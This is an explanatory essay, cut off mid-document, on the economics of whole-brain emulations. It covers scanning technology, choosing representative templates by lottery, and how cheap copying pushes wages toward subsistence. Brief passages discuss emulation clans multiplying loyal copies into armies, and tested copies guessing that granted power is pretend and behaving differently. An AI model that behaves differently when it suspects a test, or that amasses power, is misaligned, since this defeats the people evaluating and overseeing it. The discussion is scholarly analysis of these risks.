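# Economic pressure toward a few dominant templates in an economy of brain emulations

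## Brain emulations, templates and clans

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the signal processing of one particular human brain closely enough to behave like that person. Nobody has built one. The idea is old in science fiction, and a small research field has worked toward it since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen to work and wages if such software became cheap, and concluded that copies of a small number of very productive people would do most jobs. Ordinary hiring might therefore undo efforts to make the first emulated people resemble the population at large.

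### From a brain to a running program

Emulating a brain starts with mapping it. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The procedure destroys the brain, so Hanson expects the first scans to kill the people scanned, and expects those people to be at the peak of their careers.

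A wiring map shows which cells connect, but not how each cell behaves. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* describes the usual remedy. Researchers compile a parts list of neuron types, build one mathematical model for each type, and assume the model holds for every cell of that type, much as an engineer assumes all resistors work alike. Each model has adjustable numbers, such as how fast a neuron recovers after firing or how strongly a synapse (the junction between two neurons) passes on a signal. Researchers set these numbers using recordings from living brains.

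A computer then runs all these models together. Each digital neuron takes in signals from its neighbours, computes a response and passes it on. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, the physician and researcher Max Schons argues that a viable emulation also needs hormones, some cells that are not neurons, and plasticity, meaning changes in the wiring that result from activity. Without plasticity, an emulated worker could hardly learn a new job. The program also needs a virtual or robotic body to feed it sights and sounds and turn its output into speech and movement.

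*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a "simulation" if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an "emulation" if it matches them by reproducing the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in that person's style, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

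An emulated mind is a program, so its complete state at any instant is a set of stored numbers. Most of the odd features of an emulation economy follow from that.

Operators can save an emulation by writing those numbers to storage. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of subjective time. Operators can also load the same numbers into a second, empty machine to create a new emulation with exactly the same memories and habits. The two begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences.

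Copying an emulation is also far cheaper than making the first one, because it requires paying only for a file transfer and a computer, not for a brain scan. According to the LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, scanning a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 10²¹ bytes of raw images, while the wiring information in them comes to a few petabytes, several hundred thousand times less.

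An emulation's speed depends on its hardware, because the program computes each state of the brain from the one before, and faster machines compute more states per second. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience about six weeks in an hour, while one running at a thousandth of human speed would take almost three years to experience a day. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster, so an hour of experienced work costs roughly the same at any speed in that range.

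Deletion is also simple. The operator erases the running state and may keep an archived copy. Hanson expects most emulations at any moment to be temporary copies that finish a short task and then end. Even if this is technically possible, the law might forbid it or let people veto copies of themselves.

### One lawyer, a thousand jobs

Suppose a laboratory scans one experienced lawyer. She is now a *template*, meaning the scanned person, or a saved state of that person, from which copies are made. Law firms run a thousand copies of her, each in a different job. Those copies form her *clan*, Hanson's word for all the copies descended from one original human.

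Some copies will specialise. If one of them spends three years on patent law, a firm can save her state and make two hundred patent lawyers from it. That saved state is a second template, but the new workers still belong to the same clan because they all descend from the same woman.

Now suppose that the laboratory has also scanned a hundred other people, each of whom has found work for only ten copies. The world then contains 2,000 running emulations. The lawyer is one of 101 people scanned, just under 1 percent, but her clan's *share*, the fraction of all running emulations that belongs to it, is one half.

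The gap between those two numbers makes representation difficult. There are 101 different people on the list of scans, but half the workforce consists of copies of the same lawyer. Shares can also change very quickly. If the firms pause 500 of her copies one evening, her clan falls from a half to a third of everyone running, even though no one has been born, moved house or changed their mind. If most copies do last only for a single task, such swings might be routine.

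### What Hanson forecasts, and what he assumes

In Hanson's forecast, emulations replace humans in most jobs, perhaps within a century. An employer who needs more workers can copy them, so pay falls until it barely exceeds the cost of the hardware and its upkeep. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members are about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The economy doubles every few weeks, and biological humans live comfortably at its margins.

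Hanson offers this as a baseline scenario. He fixes a few explicit assumptions and uses standard economics and other mainstream science to work out their consequences. The forecast depends on all of these assumptions.

- Brains can be emulated, and emulations are cheap to make.
- Markets are competitive and lightly regulated. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but he thinks the surveillance this would require is hard to manage.
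- Nobody can usefully redesign an emulated mind "beyond a limited set of tweaks", because complex brains remain poorly understood. An engineer cannot take one person's judgement and splice in another's patience.
- Other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so that there is a long period in which emulated labour is in demand.

Under the third assumption, engineers can make only small adjustments to an emulated mind, so an employer who wants a better worker has to start from a better template. A clan's success therefore depends on the qualities of the one human who was scanned to create it. If engineers could rewrite minds freely, it would matter little whom they had scanned, since they could edit a mediocre worker into a brilliant one.

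The last assumption now looks much weaker, because purpose-built AI has advanced much faster than emulation since 2016. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with such AI for cognitive work. According to the post, most of the value of investing in emulation lies in a narrow and unlikely case where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. Hanson's forecast is therefore best read as conditional on emulations doing most of the work, either because other AI fell short or because governments held it back. In the second case, there would already be a powerful regulator, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption of light regulation.

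### How far off a human emulation is

Complete wiring maps exist only for very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 300 neurons. Research teams have also mapped the adult fruit fly. In September 2026 an international consortium published a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes it as the largest whole-brain map so far. Even with AI tracing the cells, the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

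Researchers have reconstructed only fragments of mammalian brains. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. The largest in a human is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of a brain that has some 86 billion neurons. The team identified roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample and had fully checked 104 of them at the first release.

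Recording activity is harder still. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The closest attempts reached about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm. The researchers expect comprehensive recording in humans to stay permanently out of reach, for both physical and ethical reasons. If so, anyone building a human emulation would have to infer how cells behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

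In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a map of the fly brain's wiring to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons. The model cells were simple, and the only adjustable number was the overall strength of a synapse. When checked against experiments on feeding and grooming, 91 percent of the model's 164 predictions were correct. That is impressive for such a crude model, but its neurons were silent until stimulated, and it left out most of the chemistry that modulates a real brain. Schons points out that it also did not reproduce flight, learning or song.

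In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly and released a video of the digital insect walking. Eon had joined a wiring map to a model body and used reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to make the body move. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues made a digital fly walk with the wiring of a worm, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. If a worm's wiring can make a digital fly walk, then walking is poor evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Hanson is an adviser to the company, and Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* notes that he reposted a fellow adviser's objection to the word "uploaded".

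The episode is also a warning about human templates. A program that does a lawyer's routine work might be an emulation of her or a loose imitation trained to look right. An employer might not care which, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who had counted on her being faithfully reproduced.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than data. Researchers at Fudan University have already run a network of 86 billion model neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. By Schons's account, it simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of real speed. Its wiring was extrapolated from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, so it did not reproduce any person's actual connections. A newer project at Stanford aims to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data to be collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims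 to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility.

Estimates of the remaining distance vary and change quickly. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion, nearly all of it for human proofreading. Schons now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million, thanks to better tissue expansion, coloured protein labels for neurons and automated proofreading. The human brain is a thousand times larger. With today's electron microscopes, scanning one within a decade would take around 30,000 machines running in parallel. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the official summary of the longer report, suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. It places a human project a decade or more away and puts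 its cost at $10 billion or more. Schons expects the first human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades". These guesses come from people who want the field to attract money and talent, so they may well be too early, but the fall in the mouse estimate is a reason not to dismiss them.

### Whose minds

Some people propose emulation as a safer route to powerful AI because a machine built on the architecture of a human brain might share human values without engineers having to specify them. Schons initially had roughly that hope but is now less certain, and the LessWrong post calls the safety case weak. Any merit the idea has depends on who is scanned, since an emulation would inherit that person's values, loyalties and blind spots.

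The choice of whom to scan would then determine whose values the new workforce starts with. Investors would presumably favour people who earn well. A government or an international body might prefer a first set of templates that reflects the population, picked by lottery, quotas or a mix of the two. But that body would choose only whom to scan, and employers would then decide how many copies of each person to run. There is no emulation economy to observe, so any account of what would happen to a representative set of templates once copying begins has to rest on argument, calculation and parallels from other fields.

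## Choosing templates to represent people

Whoever picks the first templates may be picking the ancestors of most future workers, because even a single uploaded brain could turn into a vast population, as Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out. One response is to treat the choice as a political decision that needs *legitimacy*, meaning that those affected have reason to accept it because of how it was made, whatever its results. A *representative panel*, a first set of templates chosen to reflect the population without considering productivity, is an attempt to achieve this.

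### Reasons to accept the choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of "legitimacy". For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if people believe it is. In the normative sense, it is legitimate only if its power is justified. The normative sense is the useful one here, since a good advertising campaign might persuade people that almost any choice of templates was fair.

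John Locke based legitimate authority on consent. Actual consent is out of reach here, because eight billion people will not agree on a list of names and the emulations, who have the most at stake, do not exist yet. Immanuel Kant proposed a hypothetical test, under which a law is acceptable if everyone could have consented to it. A company that scanned its own founders would presumably fail that test. A fair lottery has a better chance of passing, because nobody who loses can complain that the organisers preferred someone else's money or opinions. The philosopher John Simmons objects that hypothetical consent shows only that an arrangement is morally justified, whereas legitimacy requires actual consent. A public vote on the selection rules, held before anyone knows whom the lottery will pick, would partly meet his objection.

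Political theorists call selection by lot *sortition*. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, set out the standard case for it, equality and resistance to capture, before criticising it. Elections favour people with money, fame or connections, and nearly half the members of the US Congress are worth over a million dollars, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance. People chosen by lot also owe no favours to wealthy backers. Greene (2026), in a review of Alexander Guerrero's book *Lottocracy* that shares its title, suspects that much of Guerrero's loyalty to lotteries comes from the idea that rulers chosen this way owe their power to nobody.

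Capture is a concrete worry with templates because the people who control the scanners could scan themselves and their friends, who would each gain a clan of copies. A lottery takes that decision away from them. It also makes the result hard to predict, and *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) lists unpredictability among the obstacles to bribery.

Differences in outlook are another argument for choosing a varied panel of templates. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley warns against assuming that an emulation will serve human values because it has them. People want things for themselves, which is different from wanting other humans to have them. A workforce copied from one person, however decent, would share that person's loyalties, while a varied panel would at least start with people who object to different things.

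Landa and Pevnick mainly object that lotteries require deference, because voters can remove a bad elected representative but not someone chosen by lot. They also see no clear reason to expect lotteries to resist capture better than elections do. Both objections seem stronger for templates. A template's copies could run indefinitely, and the firms that own their hardware could pressure them even if the draw was fair. The comparison with political office is loose, though, because selection gives a template descendants rather than an assembly member's few months of influence.

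### Whom to upload first

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) worked out a procedure for choosing the first person to emulate. They expect emulations to become superintelligent and compare the decision to choosing "what sort of god we would like to have for ourselves". For guidance, they look at how people have chosen astronauts, DNA donors for the Human Genome Project and the first patients to receive animal tissue.

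They reject a popular election. A US president only has to meet requirements for age, residency and citizenship, and they think this may work in a large country with some checks on power. They would rather choose someone with the qualities of a good Supreme Court justice, such as impartiality and empathy.

Their process starts with a worldwide call for volunteers, on social media, billboards and whatever else the project can afford, so that poor people are not excluded. Applicants supply their age, ethnic background and medical history, write a short essay and read an account of the risks. Researchers exclude anyone younger than 21, the highest age of majority in the world, or older than 65, the age limit for pilots. They also exclude people with significant brain injuries or dementia, people with diagnoses including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and several personality disorders, and anyone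 convicted of a violent crime. Members of the research team and their close relatives cannot apply, since they might feel pressure to volunteer.

The remaining applicants take tests of personality, values and intelligence. Feygin and colleagues want these to be "a bit long and tedious", so that half-hearted applicants give up, and would provide help for people who cannot read. A manageable number of applicants then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the budget allows. The researchers see how they behave when they are not trying to look good on an application form, teach them any missing skills and give them time to back out. Presumably the research team then makes the final choice.

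Scanning would expose a volunteer's memories, including memories of family and friends, so Feygin and colleagues suggest seeking consent from close relations too. They also ask whether an emulation would have to honour a contract that only the original human signed.

If the project can afford several templates, they would also choose people from many ethnic and cultural backgrounds, partly because the public will more readily accept an emulation that speaks like them and knows their traditions. But their ideal candidate also scores high on achievement, self-direction and stimulation, and cares less about tradition and power. The people selected would therefore know their community's traditions but not be especially attached to them. The preference for these values rests on research that links certain values to personal happiness. That research is weak evidence about how someone's copies would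 behave and a poor reason to exclude devout people.

Candidates should also dislike conflict, feel positive about humanity and be optimistic about the future, which narrows the field further. By the end of the paper, the preference is for uploading a team of AI safety researchers together. Even if organisers insisted on equal numbers of men and women from every continent, everyone chosen would still be an optimistic, agreeable AI safety researcher. They would differ mostly in background, but the argument for a representative panel requires variety in what people care about.

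### How citizens' assemblies draw their members

Organisers already use lotteries to choose the members of citizens' assemblies, groups of ordinary people who study a policy question and make recommendations. An Irish assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed it in 2018. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, count well over a thousand such assemblies in existing records. They report that organisers used one free website, Panelot, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

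The organisers first invite a large random sample of residents. Those who accept form a pool, and a computer program draws the final panel from it at random, subject to quotas. For example, a panel of 40 might have to include 19 to 21 women.

Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, found that a median of 4 percent of invitees accepted, among the 343 cases with usable figures. Those who accept are not typical. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that members of Lisbon's assembly, which did not use quotas, more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, as elected politicians do. Some organisers try to correct for this when they send invitations. Climate Assembly UK sent a fifth of its 30,000 letters to people in the lowest-income postcodes, according to The Conversation's *Citizen assemblies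 and the challenges of democratic equality*.

Quotas make a panel match the population's proportions, but they give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose half of a population has a degree, but 800 of the 1,000 volunteers do. If a panel of 100 must have 50 graduates, each graduate who volunteers has a 1 in 16 chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 1 in 4 chance. With many overlapping quotas, it can be very hard even to find out whether any panel meets them all. Older programs added people one at a time while trying to avoid breaking a quota, and nobody controlled each person's chance of selection.

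*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes LEXIMIN, a program that controls each volunteer's chance of selection. It builds a collection of valid panels and assigns each a probability, making the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as the quotas allow. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on, before drawing one panel. In one real case, 312 volunteers competed for 35 seats, an average chance of 11.2 percent. The lowest chance was at most 0.32 percent under an older program, LEGACY, and 6.7 percent under LEXIMIN.

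Under LEXIMIN, volunteers can sometimes guarantee themselves a seat by lying about their characteristics, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). This weakness would be serious here because many more people might cheat to found a clan than to get onto a committee about food waste.

The program also spreads its probability over rather few panels, so some volunteers may nearly always appear together and some combinations may never appear. De Azevedo and Gölz therefore wrote MaxEntropy, which gives every valid panel the same probability. This is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random from the pool until one meets the quotas, but MaxEntropy is fast enough to be practical. It handled 78 of 86 real selection problems. When the researchers withheld one set of quotas, such as those for age, MaxEntropy was more likely than LEXIMIN and related programs to satisfy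 them by chance. This is an advantage for choosing templates, because nobody could write a quota for every trait that might later matter. However, individual chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN, although another version of MaxEntropy can target fairer chances.

Quotas usually cover one characteristic at a time. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that having the right numbers of women and of young people does not guarantee the right number of young women. Feygin and colleagues want a long final stage partly so that doubters can leave, but each departure would leave a quota unfilled. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) addresses the problem of dropouts in assemblies.

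No program can select people who never volunteered. Spada and Peixoto stress that quotas correct only for traits the organisers measure, and shyness or distrust of politics, which census categories don't capture, may keep people away from an assembly. People would have much stronger reasons to refuse emulation, since the early scans would probably kill the volunteer. Their willingness would depend heavily on whether they think the copy would still be them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Just over a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. Volunteers for scanning would come disproportionately from people who hold the first view, and quotas for other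 traits wouldn't correct for this, since a quota for Catholics, for example, could be filled only with Catholics willing to have their brains sliced.

Compulsion would mean killing people against their will, and even compulsory service does not guarantee a representative group. Spada and Peixoto note that American juries still skew toward white, older and more educated people. They conclude that assemblies should stop claiming to represent the whole population and defend themselves on other grounds, such as including people whom existing institutions leave out, or preventing organised minorities from dominating. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg likewise sees random selection as promising for popular oversight of elites rather than for accurately representing the popular will. This weaker defence applies fairly well to templates, since a panel of unusual volunteers would represent humanity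 poorly but would still be much better than a panel of the founders' friends.

Organisers could also keep adding to the panel. Permanent assemblies typically replace their members every six months or every year, as *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) describes. Regularly drawing new candidates for scanning would give people who refused at first a chance to change their minds, perhaps after meeting an emulation.

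### How large a panel would have to be

Even if organisers could avoid self-selection and draw templates at random from the whole population, small panels would still miss many uncommon traits. If a fraction *p* of people has some trait, the chance that a random panel of *n* people contains nobody with it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a trait that 1 percent of people have, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, with a panel of 100, and about 1 in 23,000 with a panel of 1,000.

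Chance that a random panel contains nobody with a given trait:

| Panel size | 10% of people have it | 1% have it | 0.1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5% | 67% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | below 0.001% | 4.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | below 0.001% | 0.004% | 37% |

The median assembly in the database that Spada and Peixoto used has 40 members. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who first proposed such bodies, imagined about a thousand members.

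A population has many small minorities, so a random panel can miss many of them. If fifty different traits each belong to 1 percent of people, a random panel of 100 will lack about eighteen of them on average. Quotas can ensure that a few of the fifty are included, but only those that somebody thought to list. Covering every combination of traits takes a still larger panel. Spada and Peixoto take four characteristics with five equal groups each, plus two genders, and get 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel would need at least 1,250 members to include one person of each kind.

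One person is also a poor sample of a minority. If a panel of 100 includes anyone from a 1 percent minority, it will often include only one, and every emulation with that background would then be a copy of that person, with the same temperament and politics. A panel of 1,000 would usually include between four and sixteen such people, who could disagree with one another.

Self-selection undoes much of the benefit of a large panel. If people with a 1 percent trait volunteer at a tenth of the normal rate, they make up about 0.1 percent of the pool, and a panel of 1,000 chosen without a quota for them has about a 36 percent chance of including none of them. If their religion forbids scanning, a panel of any size will leave them out.

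The early panels would probably be tiny, because scanning a single human brain would take so many microscopes and years. Unless scanning gets vastly cheaper before anyone runs the first emulation, the choice at the beginning will be between one person and a handful, and neither will represent people well.

### The case for picking a few people

Lotteries also have a problem with panel size, because a panel large enough to include most minorities is large enough to include dangerous people. Dearnaley estimates that a few percent of the population are sociopaths or psychopaths. If the figure is 2 percent, a random panel of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one, and a panel of 1,000 would have about twenty. They would be more dangerous as templates than as members of a large assembly, where they could be outvoted, because a single template could be copied into an army.

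Shulman expects competition to favour groups of related emulations he calls superorganisms, whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save the state of one loyal, alert member, run billions of copies of it as soldiers, police or officials, and replace each copy before experience changed its views. Unless some global authority controlled the process, the values of a few early emulations could spread very far. Shulman therefore suggests steering early emulations "in benevolent directions, through careful selection, testing, and cultivation".

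Emulations could be tested much more thoroughly than Feygin and colleagues could test live volunteers. Shulman describes putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers watch the software itself. Trainers could also try different kinds of education on thousands of copies and build the next generation from those that turned out best. If these methods worked, a judgement about an emulation's character might deserve much more trust than one about a human's, since no employer can interview a human a thousand times and wipe their memory in between. But the methods would involve creating and deleting large numbers of people just to test them, and some of the best candidates might refuse to take part.

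A small group also has practical advantages. It needs fewer scans, so work could begin sooner, and researchers could get to know each person well. If the early emulations will mostly do dangerous technical research, it makes sense to prefer people who understand the danger.

Dearnaley doubts that good character is enough. Emulations "are not aligned", he writes, "not even the best of them", and even a very moral person with superhuman abilities might become a meddling autocrat. A test could give a copy pretend power, but it would reveal little if the copy guessed that the power wasn't real. A committee looking for proven character will also tend to recognise it in people like its own members, a bias that a lottery is meant to prevent.

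Shulman's plan for keeping the peace requires more than one clan. He imagines rival powers enforcing treaties through joint teams of inspectors, with copies from each clan on every team and each able to report the others. Copies of a single admirable person could not check one another this way, because they would tend to share the same blind spots. So even if the first templates are hand-picked, they should include people who disagree with one another.

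Organisers could combine the two approaches by publishing a short list of exclusions in advance, such as convictions for violence, and holding a lottery among everyone who passes. That would keep the early stages of Feygin and colleagues' procedure and drop the search for an ideal personality. Each extra test might make the selection somewhat safer, but it would also give the people it excluded a reason to reject the result. Strict tests are easier to defend if the copies will run a police force than if they will do the accounts. For ordinary jobs, the bigger problem with a lottery is probably lost output, since most of the people it picked would be less productive than the best available workers.

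## How cheap copying makes small productivity differences decisive

A human lawyer who is 3 percent less productive than the best in town can still make a good living, because the best lawyer has limited hours and can't serve every client. Copying removes that limit. If copies of the best lawyer can work in a thousand offices at once, clients have little reason to hire anyone else, and the second-best lawyer may not find work at any wage that pays for his hardware. Most members of a representative panel would be in the same position as the second-best lawyer.

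### One willing lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines somebody offering to copy an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes she might agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether the copy could earn enough for some minimum standard of living.

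A lawyer may weigh the pleasure of having copies around against the extra competition for work, but there will still be some lowest income at which she agrees to be copied. If contract lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need savings, because a lender can pay for its computer and take repayment from its wages. While pay stays above her minimum, the lawyer has reason to accept the next offer too, and each new copy pushes pay down a little further.

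Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and most would leave the profession if pay fell below $60,000, but one emulated lawyer would accept $15,000. As copies of her enter the market, pay falls toward $15,000 and the others leave. Cheaper legal advice attracts more customers, so the number of contract lawyers grows, but most of them are now her copies.

Hanson's argument needs only a few people like this, but enough that they can't conspire to keep wages high. A single willing lawyer might stop copying herself early to protect her own pay, but two rivals would each expect the other to keep copying. A larger panel represents the population better, which also makes it more likely to include two people who would undo it by accepting such terms. If one person in a hundred would accept, a random panel of 100 has about a one in four chance of including at least two of them, and a panel of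 1,000 almost certainly does.

The lawyer in this story wins because she will accept a low income, even if she isn't especially good at law. But Hanson specifies in a footnote that he means wages per product, not per hour. Someone who works twice as fast can match a rival's price and still earn twice as much an hour, so either skill or frugality lets a worker charge less. Lenders would look for both, and Hanson expects them to seek out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they are the most likely to repay. The result is *market selection*, in which many separate decisions about whom to hire, fund and copy change clans' shares.

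The essay also gives reasons why this might be slow or incomplete. New workers learn most of a job by watching colleagues, which takes time. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so they would replace programmers before cleaners. Copies of one person also think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades. In contract law, though, uniformity might help, because a client who has worked with one copy knows what to expect from the next. A trade in which no emulation is trained offers only brief protection, because lenders will fund copies to learn it if it pays enough to cover the cost of learning.

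### What a wage has to cover

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a rule for how far wages would fall once factories could build hardware quickly. In symbols, it is

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *c*

Here *w* is what one copy earns over its working life and *h* is the cost of renting and running its hardware. *T* is the cost of training an emulation for the job, *n* is the number of trained copies who share that cost, and *c* is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of work.

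If *T*/*n* and *c* are both close to zero, the copy earns a *subsistence wage*, just enough to cover the hardware, energy and upkeep needed to run it. The training cost per copy, *T*/*n*, is small for common jobs and large for rare ones. If it costs $3 million to train a patent lawyer and only ten copies find work, each has to earn $300,000 more than its hardware costs, compared with $30 more if 100,000 copies find work.

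The last term is there because a clan with no rival could charge nearly as much as its customers would pay. The price will fall only if a second clan enters the trade, and it will enter only if it expects to gain.

Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages would be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. He argues that most humans before the industrial era lived on wages like these, although emulations need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain. Both figures of 1,000 are his judgement, and nobody can test them. If they are about right, a representative panel of 1,000 people would supply enough scans. They would probably be less able than the people Hanson imagines, but they could still undercut one another.

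### Two templates near subsistence

Suppose two templates, Ana and Ben, both review contracts. Each copy costs $10 per hour worked, and training is cheap enough to ignore for now. Ben reviews 100 pages an hour and Ana reviews 103. Firms pay by the page.

| Price per page | Ana's hourly income after hardware | Ben's hourly income after hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $41.50 | $40.00 |
| 12 cents | $2.36 | $2.00 |
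| 10 cents | $0.30 | $0.00 |
| 9.8 cents | $0.09 | −$0.20 |

At 50 cents a page, both lawyers easily cover their hardware costs, and a firm might not notice that Ana is faster. At 9.8 cents, Ana can still pay for her hardware but Ben cannot, so his copies stop running unless somebody subsidises them. Ana can continue until the price falls to about 9.7 cents. The 3 percent difference in their output is the same in every row, but near subsistence it determines whose copies keep running.

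A small productivity difference is decisive only if clans don't differ by as much in other ways, and they probably would. Suppose training costs $3 million per clan and each copy works for 10,000 hours. If Ana's clan has 1,000 copies, training adds 30 cents to the cost of each hour, which uses up her whole advantage at 10 cents a page. If Ben's clan has 100,000 copies, training adds only 0.3 cents. An established clan might therefore keep its market against a slightly better newcomer for a long time, and which members of a panel the laboratory happened to scan first would matter a great deal.

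Attitudes to death could matter even more. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as one who works eight hours and rests sixteen. If Ben agrees to make such copies and Ana refuses, his hardware cost falls to $3.33 an hour and he can break even at 3.3 cents a page. Ana would have to review 300 pages an hour to match him. Hanson expected competition to favour people who see a copy's end as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. If he is right, people who find the practice abhorrent might be the first to disappear from a representative panel, however talented they are.

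### Whether copies would undercut one another

Ben can't go below 10 cents, so Ana's copies can charge slightly less than that, instead of cutting their price to 9.7 cents, and keep almost 30 cents an hour. Hanson makes this argument in *Boost For Being Best*, a blog post containing draft text for the paperback of *The Age of Em*. He writes that even under the most severe competition, the best clan can earn the difference between its productivity and that of the second-best clan, which he estimates at a little over 3 percent.

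He converts that margin into leisure. In a 70-hour working week, the best clan could take about 20 extra minutes off each day, on top of the breaks that make workers most productive. If the two best clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the best could take 30 extra minutes and the second-best 10.

The calculation works only if Ana's copies refuse to compete with one another, and a commenter on the post doubted that they would. The commenter argued that owners will rent any free computer to the highest bidder, and that many emulations would rather hand over everything they earn than not run at all. If Ana's copies are making 30 cents an hour, another copy who would otherwise stay switched off will offer to do the work for 29, and then another for 28. The wage keeps falling until it equals the hardware cost, and even then only the most productive clan survives.

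Hanson replied that the clan binds its members by contract. It pays for a member's training and marketing, and in return takes a fraction of the wages. A member may make a copy to fill a new job only if that copy will pay the clan's fraction too, which rules out jobs at bare subsistence. He called such contracts necessary because without them a clan can't recover its fixed costs and goes bankrupt. The idea goes back to his 1994 essay, which compared training an emulation to developing software. A family of copies might sell its labour well above the cost of running one more copy, and might take the decision to copy away from individual members to protect that price.

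The critic was unconvinced, because contracts need enforcement and a copy who faces deletion has nothing to lose by breaking one. A single member who escapes and sells copies of herself at a lower price is enough to destroy the clan's profit margin. If the clan owned its members outright, it would still need some way to stop them escaping, and they would be clever and want to leave.

The critic's price war is plausible for skills that already exist, because an escaped copy brings her training with her and has no debt to repay. It is less plausible as a permanent state. If runaway copies could immediately undercut every trained worker, nobody would lend money to train the next one, and an employer or a government would have to pay. Hanson shows why successful clans would need enforceable contracts, but that need doesn't guarantee that the contracts could be enforced. Software companies sell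 programs for more than the cost of copying them, helped by copyright law and despite a good deal of piracy. Courts might similarly limit runaway copies by acting against the owners of the computers they need to work.

That kind of enforcement requires somebody to know which copies are running and where. Clan contracts need less surveillance than a global limit on copying would, because each clan has to watch only its own members. But a government that could help clans find their runaways would already have much of the surveillance it needed to count everyone's copies.

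Other commenters asked who would receive the surplus. One pointed out that when a new technology appears, a clan might do best to have one member learn it, switch the rest off and make new copies from her, but that the rest would be unlikely to vote for this. Hanson thought clans were a best case for an organisation that its members could control, because the members are so similar, but he agreed that it isn't obvious how they would spend a surplus. He had told io9 that supply and demand predict the price of work but don't determine whether the workers are free citizens or slaves, though he expected slavery to bring little profit when wages are close to subsistence.

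A page costs 9.7 cents if the critic is right and slightly under 10 if Hanson is right. Ben can't pay for his hardware at either price, so the difference only affects how well Ana's copies live.

### Whether anyone would hire emulations

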